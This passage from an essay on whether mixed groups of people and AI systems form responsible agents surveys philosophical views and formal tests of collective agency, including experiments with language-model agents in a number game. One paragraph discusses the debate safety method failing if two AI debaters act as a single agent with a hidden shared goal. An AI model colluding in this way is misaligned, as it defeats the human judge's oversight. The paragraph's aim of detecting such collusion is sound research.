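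One objection is that we don't need to blame the mixed group, because its human members already form a group agent that we can blame instead. Storrs-Fox replies with the example of a firm's left-handed staff. As a group, they have no goals of their own and do nothing, because they coordinate only as part of the whole firm. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI systems would not make them a group agent. The reply works well when the people are scattered among the AI systems. It doesn't apply to a board of directors that meets, votes and issues instructions, since the board may be a group agent whether humans or AI systems work below it. Storrs-Fox claims only that many mixed groups would contain no human group agent.

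The more doubtful premise is that AI systems have no moral grasp. Miller would accept it, because Miller thinks that moral judgment requires emotions and caring about others, and that robots care about nothing. List requires only the ability to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately. Language models make moral judgments and refuse some requests because of them. By List's standard, we would have to test how well and how reliably they do this, and a system that did well enough could take a person's place in Storrs-Fox's argument.

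The public may also judge such cases by how much the AI decided. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people held an AI more causally responsible for an outcome when the AI had chosen the means or the goal. However, something can cause an outcome without being culpable for it, as the weather can.

### The denial that groups or robots are responsible

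In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue against holding either groups or robots responsible. They accept that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', but point out that the members want this and designed the group to work that way. The members also gave the group its purpose, and it can act only through what they intentionally do. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a group is a subordinate agent and that it would be unfair to hold it morally responsible in its own right.

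Their argument about robots is meant to hold even for one that engineers have built with consciousness, emotions and the capacity to reflect on its values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. The dean secretly has Beth brainwashed so that she has Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Yet Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how Beth acquired her values.

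Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth. Even a robot that learns must start with a goal, such as a reward to maximise, that people gave it and that it can't get rid of. Genes and upbringing shape human values too, but Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up those values to become a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they extend the argument to groups of people and robots. They hold that if robots can't be moral agents, then robots can't bear part of the responsibility as members of a group either.

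The claim that members control their group's purpose fits a club whose founders still run it, but it fits an old bank less well, since today's loan officers had no say in what the bank is for. It fits arrangement C even less, because the office there issues most of its refusals through AI systems and so doesn't act only through the intentional actions of its human members. Hakli and Mäkelä say that robots, unlike human groups, can come to act without continuous human control. A mixed group can too, and their case against blaming it then has to rest mainly on engineered values. Storrs-Fox could grant that the AI members bear no responsibility and still hold that the group does, because of where its people are placed.

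### List's proposal for high-stakes AI

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held nobody adequately responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and List expects autonomous AI to create more such gaps, because a system might do serious harm even if everyone who built, owned and operated it was careful.

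List proposes that regulators prevent gaps in responsibility by allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives take on full responsibility for what it does. Insurance or other assets should back either arrangement so that victims can get compensation. List does not argue that a company or an AI system must be responsible just because there would otherwise be a gap. We don't blame a hurricane, for example, even when there is nobody else to blame for the damage.

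Developers could try to build a moral agent by programming moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to verify, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely. Training it on examples of good decisions may bring it closer to human judgment but makes its behaviour harder to verify. Where neither approach is realistic, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. This would stop companies from handing risky decisions to an AI system and then blaming the algorithm.

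*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents asks too much. A medical system might make fewer mistakes than doctors without being a moral agent. Banning it would harm patients, and regulators could instead monitor it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The reply also considers the transfer of liability unfair. The responsibility gap arose because nobody was fully responsible, so strict liability makes someone pay for harm they were not fully responsible for. Company directors have agreed to take on such duties, but nobody has yet done so for AI, and nobody controls a system that keeps learning the way a board controls a company. No-fault insurance could compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

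The objection about medical AI counts only against requiring moral agency, since List would allow the system if someone accepted liability. The fairness objection is more serious. One could answer that nobody has to operate a high-stakes system, so it is fair to make accepting liability a condition of permission for those who choose to. The reply to List considers this answer and says we would still need to find someone who could justifiably take on the role. According to the reply, the best candidates are the people who already answer for a company, in which case ordinary company law is enough and AI needs no special rule.

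That result is convenient for mixed groups. A bank that uses a lending system earns the interest on its loans and can insure against the system's mistakes, so it seems fair for the bank to pay for them. It is less clear who should pay when one company develops an AI agent, another hosts it, and a private individual uses it.

No-fault insurance would compensate victims without establishing whether anyone had wronged them. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a class action that the families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict. If some of these families want the company to answer for what happened, a payment from a general fund would not give them that.

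### Legal personality

The families could sue UnitedHealth without proving that it has beliefs and goals, because a company is a legal person whether or not it is an agent, as the dormant shell company showed. A criminal gang may plan and act as effectively as many companies, but it can't own a building or sign a lease in its own name.

List separates legal personality, which is a set of legal powers, permissions and responsibilities, from moral personality, which belongs to beings that matter for their own sake. A university has the right to employ staff and enter contracts because it needs that right to teach and do research. Giving it this right doesn't require us to believe that it can suffer. List would likewise decide whether to give AI systems legal personality by asking whether doing so would serve the interests of people and perhaps other living creatures.

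A 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics said manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that a company's directors remain responsible for their own part in what it does even though the company is a legal person, and the same could hold for the people behind a robot. But legal personality alone wouldn't help victims much, since a robot with no money or insurance couldn't pay them.

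The bank's local office is not a legal person, so the owners of the new businesses it turned away would have to sue the bank. If the refusals were unlawful, a court could order the bank to pay, whether they were acts of a group agent, acts of particular officers, or the unplanned result of many people and AI systems each doing their jobs.

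## The view that a group is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond give a mathematical account on which a group is an agent if we can successfully predict what it does by treating its members' combined actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members need no leader, and they don't have to want the same thing. For example, when a school of fish turns away from a shark, we may predict its path better by thinking of it as one animal trying to escape than by following each fish. The school would fail Pettit's test of group agency, because it can't make promises or answer for what it does.

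This view applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups, but with a stricter standard of prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether we could predict what a group would do if someone deliberately changed its circumstances. By contrast, predicting that a bank will keep lending as it did last year requires no theory of its goals.

### Finding a single agent by intervention

Their method builds on *Discovering Agents* (2022), in which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues worked out how to find single agents by experiment. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its way of acting once its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit passes this test, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would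 have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was heading for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes where it meant to only a quarter of the time, the chances swap, and heading left is better. A mouse that learns to head left passes the test, while a clockwork mouse that keeps heading right fails, even though heading right was best before the ice changed.

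Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. An intervention fixes a variable or replaces its rule, and the model shows what else would change. The mouse's direction, its final square and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables that take a new value on every run. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that produces it. In this example, the mechanisms are how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is, and how often the cheese is on the right. Scientists usually assume that such mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. An agent violates this assumption because how it chooses depends on the other mechanisms.

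The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese once without warning, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way.

Experiments like these can also reveal what an agent wants. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

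An ordinary thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues regard the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error, whose way of acting is fixed once training ends. A bank's lending model may therefore fail the test on its own but pass it if we include the people who retrain it when borrowers' behaviour changes. A language model is harder to classify, because it may adapt without retraining if someone tells it about the change.

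### A simpler model of the same group

We also need to know when a model with one large agent accurately summarises a model with many small parts. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, discuss a vote by 99 people on a proposal. The proposal's supporters can run either, both or neither of two adverts. The voters fall into three blocs of 33, and the adverts affect everyone in a bloc the same way. A simpler model leaves out the individual votes and keeps only each bloc's total and which side won.

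We can now work out the effect of an advert either by running it in the detailed model and adding up the votes, or by running it in the simpler model directly. If both methods always give the same probabilities, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. In this example, that depends on the adverts being the only interventions we consider. If someone bribed the third voter, the simpler model would have no matching change, because the third voter isn't in it.

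Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to models that contain agents. They define an agent relative to a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. A mechanism is an agent if it responds rationally to that utility function whatever the other mechanisms are. They usually take this to mean a best response, the choice with the highest expected score with everything else held fixed. A group is then an agent if some valid abstraction of the detailed model has a single agent in the group's place. For the abstraction to be valid, each intervention we consider on the members must translate into the simpler model, and the two models must predict the same effects.

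### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems that learn by trial and error have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each choice will bring. Suppose the actor can press one of two levers. The left lever leads to a good state 20% of the time and the right lever 70% of the time. Otherwise, they lead to a bad state. The system gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state. An accurate critic will predict an average reward of 0.26 for the left lever (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 0.66 for the right (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so the actor presses the right lever.

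Neither part aims at the reward. The actor aims for the highest prediction, so if we swapped what the levers do but kept the critic's predictions the same, it would keep pressing the right-hand lever. The critic aims only for accuracy, so a correct prediction of 0.26 serves its aim as well as a correct prediction of 0.66. But if we swap what the levers do and let both parts adapt, the critic revises its predictions and the actor moves to the left-hand lever. Together they respond as a single agent that wanted the reward would.

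Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could also draw this system as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction and that its agent maximises the reward. This matters for safety because someone who examined only the parts might wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to influence the state it ends up in.

The proof relies on the critic's predictions being accurate for both levers. Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.26 for the left lever but wrongly predicts 0.1 for the right, which would give more reward. The actor presses the left lever because its prediction is higher, and the critic is accurate about that lever, so neither has an incentive to change. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by building accurate predictions for both levers into their model. A real system has to try the right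 lever often enough to learn about it.

A lending office could have the same structure. An AI system might aim only to forecast repayments accurately, while an officer approves the applications with the highest forecasts. Together they could maximise repayments, even if neither had this goal. But if the bank learns only about the loans it makes, the AI system's forecasts for rejected applicants could stay wrong.

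### When members share a goal

Kenton and colleagues devised a procedure that treats a person and a robot as one agent if they have the same utility function, meaning that they want the same things. The researchers regard this as an error that future work should correct.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under their definition, a shared goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. In a version of their example set in the lending office, Ana and an AI system can each keep records in an old format or a new one. The result is worth 1 to both if they both use the old format, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if their formats differ. If both now use the old format, neither can get a better result by switching alone, so they may stay with it indefinitely. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new format. The single-agent model therefore leaves out the possibility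 that both keep using the old format, so the pair is not a group agent.

If Ana and the AI system each assume instead that the other will adapt, both choose the new format, and the single-agent model is valid. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* includes goal alignment among its criteria for mixed groups. On the predictive view, the actor and critic show that goal alignment isn't necessary, and Ana and the AI system show that it isn't sufficient. How well the members anticipate one another can matter more than whether their goals align.

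### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home, has less and less to gain from more of it, and suffers from the world total. The simpler model replaces a country's citizens with one agent whose utility is

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. A measures how much the country gains from polluting, B how quickly the gain runs out, and D how much the world total harms it. In equilibrium, no country can do better by changing its own pollution while the others keep theirs the same. Each country therefore pollutes until a little more would bring no further benefit, which happens when A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0. Solving this for q gives

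q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

and adding up all the countries gives

Q = ½ × (sum of A/B) ÷ (1 + sum of D/B).

Suppose two countries both have A/B = 10 and D/B = 1. The world total is ½ × 20 ÷ 3 = 3.33, so each country emits 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. If a tax makes pollution less attractive in the first country and lowers its A/B to 8, the total falls to ½ × 18 ÷ 3 = 3. The first country then emits 4 − 3 = 1, and the second emits 5 − 3 = 2.

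We can check this prediction. The second country should pollute more even though nobody has done anything to its citizens, because a little extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower. If its pollution stayed at 1.67, we would have evidence against this model of the two countries as agents.

The simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, with 99 to 412 in each. The interventions lowered citizens' liking for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens into changes in each country's A/B. They then used the equilibrium formula to predict pollution after 500 interventions not used in training. As a baseline, they predicted that an intervention would change nothing.

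They compared three voting mechanisms. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report how much they value different levels of pollution, and the country chooses the level with the highest total value. Citizens also make or receive payments designed so that nobody gains by lying, typically by charging people for the loss their report causes others. In median voting, the country adopts the middle of the levels its citizens prefer, given what the other countries are doing. With a random dictator, the country picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

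| Voting mechanism | Error when predicting no change | Error when treating countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | down 95% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | down 89% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | up 9% |

The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. Treating countries as agents predicted pollution very well under VCG voting and nearly as well under median voting. Under the random dictator, it did slightly worse than predicting no change.

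The VCG result follows almost by definition, because the mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as the country's utility function. The small remaining error therefore reflects how well the network learned, not how much the countries resembled agents. The median result is more informative, because the median rule does not require a country to maximise anything.

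The model does poorly under the random dictator because nobody can predict from the intervention which citizen will be drawn. After each draw, every country still acts like a rational agent, because it does exactly what one rational citizen wants. If the same citizen ruled permanently, the equilibrium formula would fit that country perfectly, and the country's goals would be the dictator's.

A group can pass this test without having any goals beyond those of one member. A lending panel might do so if copies of one AI model held most of its seats. To show that a new agent has emerged, we would also have to show that no single member's goals predict the group's behaviour equally well.

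### When the parts never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result, Proposition 16, that could rule out a group agent without searching for its goal. They call an agent non-trivial if its way of acting differs in at least two sets of circumstances. Roughly, the proposition says that if none of the parts ever changes its way of acting in response to how the rest of the system works, then the whole is not a non-trivial agent either.

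A way of acting is a rule, not a single action. Suppose every officer in the lending office always approves applicants who earn over $50,000 and refuses everyone else. The officers treat applicants differently, but their rule never changes. If well-paid borrowers began to default, the officers would keep approving well-paid applicants, and so would the office.

The proposition has two further conditions. Every intervention in the simpler model must correspond to something we could do in the detailed model, and the simpler model must not treat different inputs to the group's decision as the same. Suppose the simpler model recorded only that someone had applied for a loan, and not what they earned. If more high earners applied, the approval rate would rise, and the office would seem to have become more generous even though every officer still followed the same rule.

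The result could be useful where people don't want AI systems to act as a single agent. In a proposed safety method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters act as a single agent with a different goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out. But debaters that learn from each other during training adapt, so the proposition could apply at most to debaters with fixed rules.

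It doesn't rule out a group agent in arrangement D either, since loan officers adapt to one another and to their manager. But it suggests a better test than whether the office returns to its pattern of lending after a disturbance, since a thermostat also brings a room back to its set temperature. We could change the effects of the office's decisions. Suppose customers gained the right to turn short loans into long ones, and many did so. If the office had the goal of keeping two thirds of its money in short loans to shops that had borrowed before, it would have to approve more of those loans to make up for the conversions. Officers who were only favouring files they could finish quickly would have no obvious reason to do this.

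### Whether anything could pass

If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, no action is better than any other, so whatever a system does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that, on their definition, everything is an agent with respect to such a function. They answer that describing something this way produces no false predictions, but no interesting ones either.

Their definition of a non-trivial agent does not solve the problem by itself. A traffic jam gets longer when a bridge gets narrower, so its behaviour differs between two sets of circumstances. Taken literally, the definition would let the jam count as a non-trivial agent that doesn't care about anything. We also have to require that the goal we ascribe to a group helps predict what it does.

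MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of this for single systems in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They imagine a range of mice that all want cheese but differ in how reliably they go towards it, and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and calculate how much better it predicts than a coin toss would. A real mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A constant utility function always scores zero, because assuming that a mouse doesn't care where it goes predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss.

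The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a small grid to reach a target, and found that even perfect behaviour scored lower when the target was larger, because more ways of moving would have reached it by accident. Similarly, we learn little about a bank's goals from seeing it keep making loans of some kind. If short loans stay near two thirds of its lending for many months, that is better evidence of a goal, though it could still have another explanation.

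A more technical version of this worry is about the translation between the two models. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if we put no limits on the translation. We then learn nothing from causal abstraction about how the network works. Jørgensen and colleagues put hardly any limits on how their definition translates interventions, and say that further limits should depend on the context.

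The example of the two countries shows the danger. Suppose the first country cuts its pollution to 1 but the second stays at 1.67, which the model did not predict. We could still make the model fit by saying that the intervention lowered A/B to 7.33 in the first country and 8.67 in the second. The formula then gives exactly 1 and 1.67. Once D/B is fixed, we can do this for any outcome by setting each country's A/B to 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q). So for every deterministic voting mechanism, some translation makes the countries look like perfect agents.

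To prevent this, we could require that a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. Then an intervention on the first country could not change the second country's A/B, and the prediction that the second country would emit 2 could fail. In the simulation, the network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens and set every country's A/B at once. For VCG and median voting, however, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated D/B more strictly, by changing only the citizens of other countries and measuring how a country's pollution varied with the world total. If the countries are agents of the kind they describe, the results should fall on a straight line. How closely they fit that line would be a better test of agency than the final error.

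The network predicted the effects of new interventions, so it had learned something about how the voting mechanisms work. But predicting no change is a weak baseline, since the interventions were designed to change pollution. A better baseline would be a second network that predicted pollution directly from the changes to citizens, without treating countries as agents. If it did just as well with no more training, the countries' supposed goals would have added nothing to the prediction.

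### Whether the answer depends on how we look

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that judging whether something is an agent requires first making choices that the thing itself doesn't settle. They consider four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal.

Applying each condition requires a choice. When a person feels her way with a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its own actions can depend on which variables we put in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can look as if it has that goal, unless we have a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A loan officer who always applies the same income rule adapts to each applicant if we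 look at her decisions, but not if we look at her rule. Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out what an agent really wants, their procedure may mistake a means to it for the goal. Suppose the officers in arrangement D earn a bonus for loans that customers repay within a year. Researchers who recorded the types of loan but not the bonuses might conclude that the office wanted short loans for their own sake. Adding the bonuses to the data could remove the basis for that conclusion.

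Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That doesn't follow from frame dependence alone. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but it has a correct value once we choose. Similarly, once we fix the variables, the permitted interventions and the kinds of goal we will consider, a prediction about a group can turn out to be false. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

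Frame dependence makes it easy to cheat, even by accident, because someone who tries enough boundaries and goals will eventually find one that fits the office's past lending. A bank should therefore choose the boundary and goal before it looks at the results. It should also expect more than one correct answer. The office might behave as an agent when head office changes its targets but not when a single officer goes on holiday, just as the model of three voting blocs predicts the effect of adverts but not of a bribe to one voter.

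### Prediction without group goals

If we could predict what a group does from its members, we might not need to treat the group as an agent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to do this for large populations of AI agents built on language models. Researchers describe social situations to a single agent and ask it many times how it would respond. They then predict what the whole population will do using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the influence of many neighbours with an average. For example, they can predict whether a post will spread without supposing that the population wants anything.

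This method suits AI agents because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, and the model responds to a given prompt in a test as it would in the population. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, so in a mixed group the method might predict the AI members well but the officers they work with poorly. A model of the whole office as one agent would be most useful if it could predict how the office would respond to a change without anyone measuring the officers separately.

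Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, objects to treating groups as black boxes. Corver accepts that we can interpret groups as having beliefs and goals, but argues that our main evidence for them should be what the members involved in the group's internal processes believe and intend. The random dictator example supports this objection because the country's goals seem from the outside to change without reason from one draw to the next, but make sense once we learn how it makes decisions.

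Someone who holds the predictive view can still use such evidence in practice. Building a causal abstraction already requires knowing which interventions on the members correspond to which changes in the group. Evidence about members' intentions could also help us choose between goals that fit the group's behaviour equally well. But the two approaches would lead to different answers about the actor and the critic. Neither of them aims at the reward, so someone who relied mainly on the members' goals would probably miss the goal of the whole.

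Jørgensen and colleagues have not tested a mixed group, and they discuss teams of language-model agents only as a possible application. Their citizens are simulated and always respond optimally, whereas real officers make mistakes, and language models may respond differently when the same facts are worded differently. Their models also describe only groups that have settled into an equilibrium, which excludes groups whose members are still learning. An office that updates its AI system every few months may never settle long enough to fit this description.

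## The view that a group is one thing when its parts carry joint information

To test by prediction whether an office is an agent, someone has to propose a goal for it first. Another approach starts from a record of what each member did and what happened next, and looks for information that the members carry jointly but none carries alone. On this view, such information separates a real collective from a mere collection of people and AI systems. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that we should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry joint information about an outcome that matters to the task. They complain that researchers now use the word so loosely that nobody can compare their claims or properly dispute them.

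### Information that nobody holds alone

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of Y have probabilities p, its uncertainty, or entropy, is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The information that X gives about Y is the amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

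Suppose Ana and an AI system each flag half of all loan applications as risky, independently of each other, and the office sends an application for a second review if exactly one of them flags it, a rule called exclusive-or. Half of all applications go to review, so learning whether a particular one does gives 1 bit of information. Knowing only whether Ana flagged an application leaves the chance of a review at one half, so her choice alone gives 0 bits, and the same is true of the AI system's choice. Both choices together determine whether the application goes to review, so they give the full 1 bit, and all of it is synergy.

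Now suppose that Ana and the AI system both copy the bakery's rating, which is equally likely to be good or bad, from a credit agency, and the office refuses the loan if the rating is bad. Either member's choice gives the full 1 bit of information, and learning the other's adds nothing. This information is redundant, so the office would still have it if either member left, whereas any synergy between them would be lost.

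Most groups have a mixture. Information decomposition divides what two members tell us about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is the redundant information, Un₁ and Un₂ are the information that only the first or only the second member gives, and Syn is the synergy. The first member alone gives Red + Un₁, the second alone gives Red + Un₂, and both together give Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn. These three equations have four unknowns, so we need another rule to determine Red. One common rule sets Red to the smaller of the amounts that the two members give individually.

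The amount of synergy depends on the rule used to measure it. Suppose a loan goes through only if both Ana and the AI system approve it, and each independently approves half of all applications. A quarter of the loans go through, so the outcome has 0.811 bits of entropy, and each member's choice alone gives 0.311 bits about it. Under the common rule, those 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. But the members decide independently, so it is odd to say they give the same information. Riedl and Rosas also describe a measure that defines synergy as the most we could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either member's choice, which gives 0.311 bits of synergy here. They accept that no measure is best for every purpose and recommend checking results with a second one.

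### Tests for a group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) turned these ideas into tests and applied them to language-model agents playing a number game. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

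The game is hard because every agent gets the same feedback. Suppose the target is 87 and all ten agents search in the same sensible way. They can alternate indefinitely between all guessing 8, which gives a total of 80, and all guessing 9, which gives 90. They could reach 87 if seven of them guessed 9 and three guessed 8, but that would require them to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl measures how far each agent's guess is from an equal share of the target, which is 8.7 here. This measure is X in the current round and X′ in the next. The group's error, V, is the sum of the guesses minus the target.

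The test of pairwise synergy decomposes what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next ones:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′) = Red + Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Syn

The group's score is the median Syn over all its pairs.

For the macro criterion, Riedl compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the agents' guesses predict it separately:

M = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

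A positive M is a sign of synergy, but a negative M is inconclusive. If ten agents all copied one signal that gave the full 1 bit about the next error, the formula would subtract the same bit ten times, and M could be 1 − 10 = −9.

The test on triplets begins with I₃, the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the group's next error. Riedl then subtracts what the most informative pair among the three gives:

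G₃ = I₃ − (largest I₂ of the three pairs)

If G₃ is positive, the three agents together reveal something that no two of them do.

Even random guesses can look related in a short game, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total but destroys any lasting roles. Another reorders the rounds in short blocks, so each agent keeps its own guesses but earlier rounds no longer lead to later ones.

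### Ten agents and a hidden number

The main experiment had 600 groups of agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In 200 groups, the agents received plain instructions, including advice to search by halving the remaining range. In another 200, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the last 200, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

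| | Plain | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Macro criterion, compared with shuffled games | higher | higher | slightly higher |
| Information from three agents (I₃) | about zero | about zero | clearly positive |
| Extra information beyond the best pair (G₃) | slightly positive | about zero | about zero |
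| Lasting differences between agents | fewest groups | more groups | most groups |

Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others turned collections of agents into collectives. Three agents' guesses gave much information about where the group was heading only in groups that received this instruction. The agents in these groups also settled into more distinct roles. One chose 8, reasoning that this would cover the lower end if another agent picked 9 or 10.

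The results fit the view less neatly than this suggests. The groups that looked most like a single unit were the least likely to have significant pairwise synergy, and their three agents together gave no more information than the best pair. Riedl explains that these groups held together mainly through redundancy, with members lining up with the same overall signal. On this account, a collective needs redundancy to keep its members on a common goal and synergy so that they contribute different things. Groups with both tended to solve the game more often, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions.

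The macro criterion also provides only weak evidence for any single group. About 3.5% of the groups passed at a threshold that 5% would pass by chance, so the case for emergence on this criterion depends on pooling hundreds of games.

In preliminary trials with 7,150 groups of three to fifteen agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of fifteen would be a little over a third of those for a group of three.

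Riedl repeated the main experiment with other models. Agents using Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% of their games under any of the instructions, although their groups, taken together, showed significant pairwise synergy. Agents using Alibaba's Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

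Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, had devised the game for people. They tested 18 groups of 2 to 17 players, and each group played ten games. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", groups of two or three needed 6.8 rounds on average and groups of ten or more needed 12.0. One person searching the same range of targets efficiently would need about 4.6. In the large groups, players became more consistent from round to round, and groups whose players differed more in how strongly they reacted finished sooner.

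Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, suggest that such roles emerge when each person tries to complement what they expect the others to do. Riedl instructed the agents to do much the same thing, whereas the people did it unprompted. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because each human group had ten games to settle into roles and each group of agents had only one.

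### Short records and missing patterns

Riedl sorts the guesses into only two categories, high and low. Two agents' guesses can then form four combinations in each round, which makes sixteen possible combinations across two consecutive rounds. A game of ten rounds has nine pairs of consecutive rounds, so at least seven of the sixteen combinations will never occur, even if both agents guess at random. These gaps will look like rules that the agents follow, which is why estimates from short records tend to be too high. To reduce the problem, Riedl adds half an observation to every combination and compares the results with the shuffled games.

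The findings still depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed steady trends from each agent's guesses, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that searched independently, only the groups told to think about others showed it. Riedl prefers this comparison because it removes patterns that would arise without any coordination. That seems reasonable, but someone who preferred the first analysis would draw the opposite conclusion about which groups were collectives.

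A game also ends when the group succeeds, so the groups that fail leave the longest records. Riedl therefore repeated some tests on just the early rounds. In the first ten rounds, the macro criterion was significant only in groups told to think about others.

The number of terms in a full decomposition also grows so fast with group size that Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more members. The bank's lending office has six officers, not counting the AI. Researchers usually measure only pairs or triplets, which can miss information that only larger sets of members carry. For example, suppose ten members vote independently with even odds, and the outcome depends on whether the number of yes votes is odd. The votes of any nine members then give 0 bits of information about the outcome.

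### Synergy without a goal

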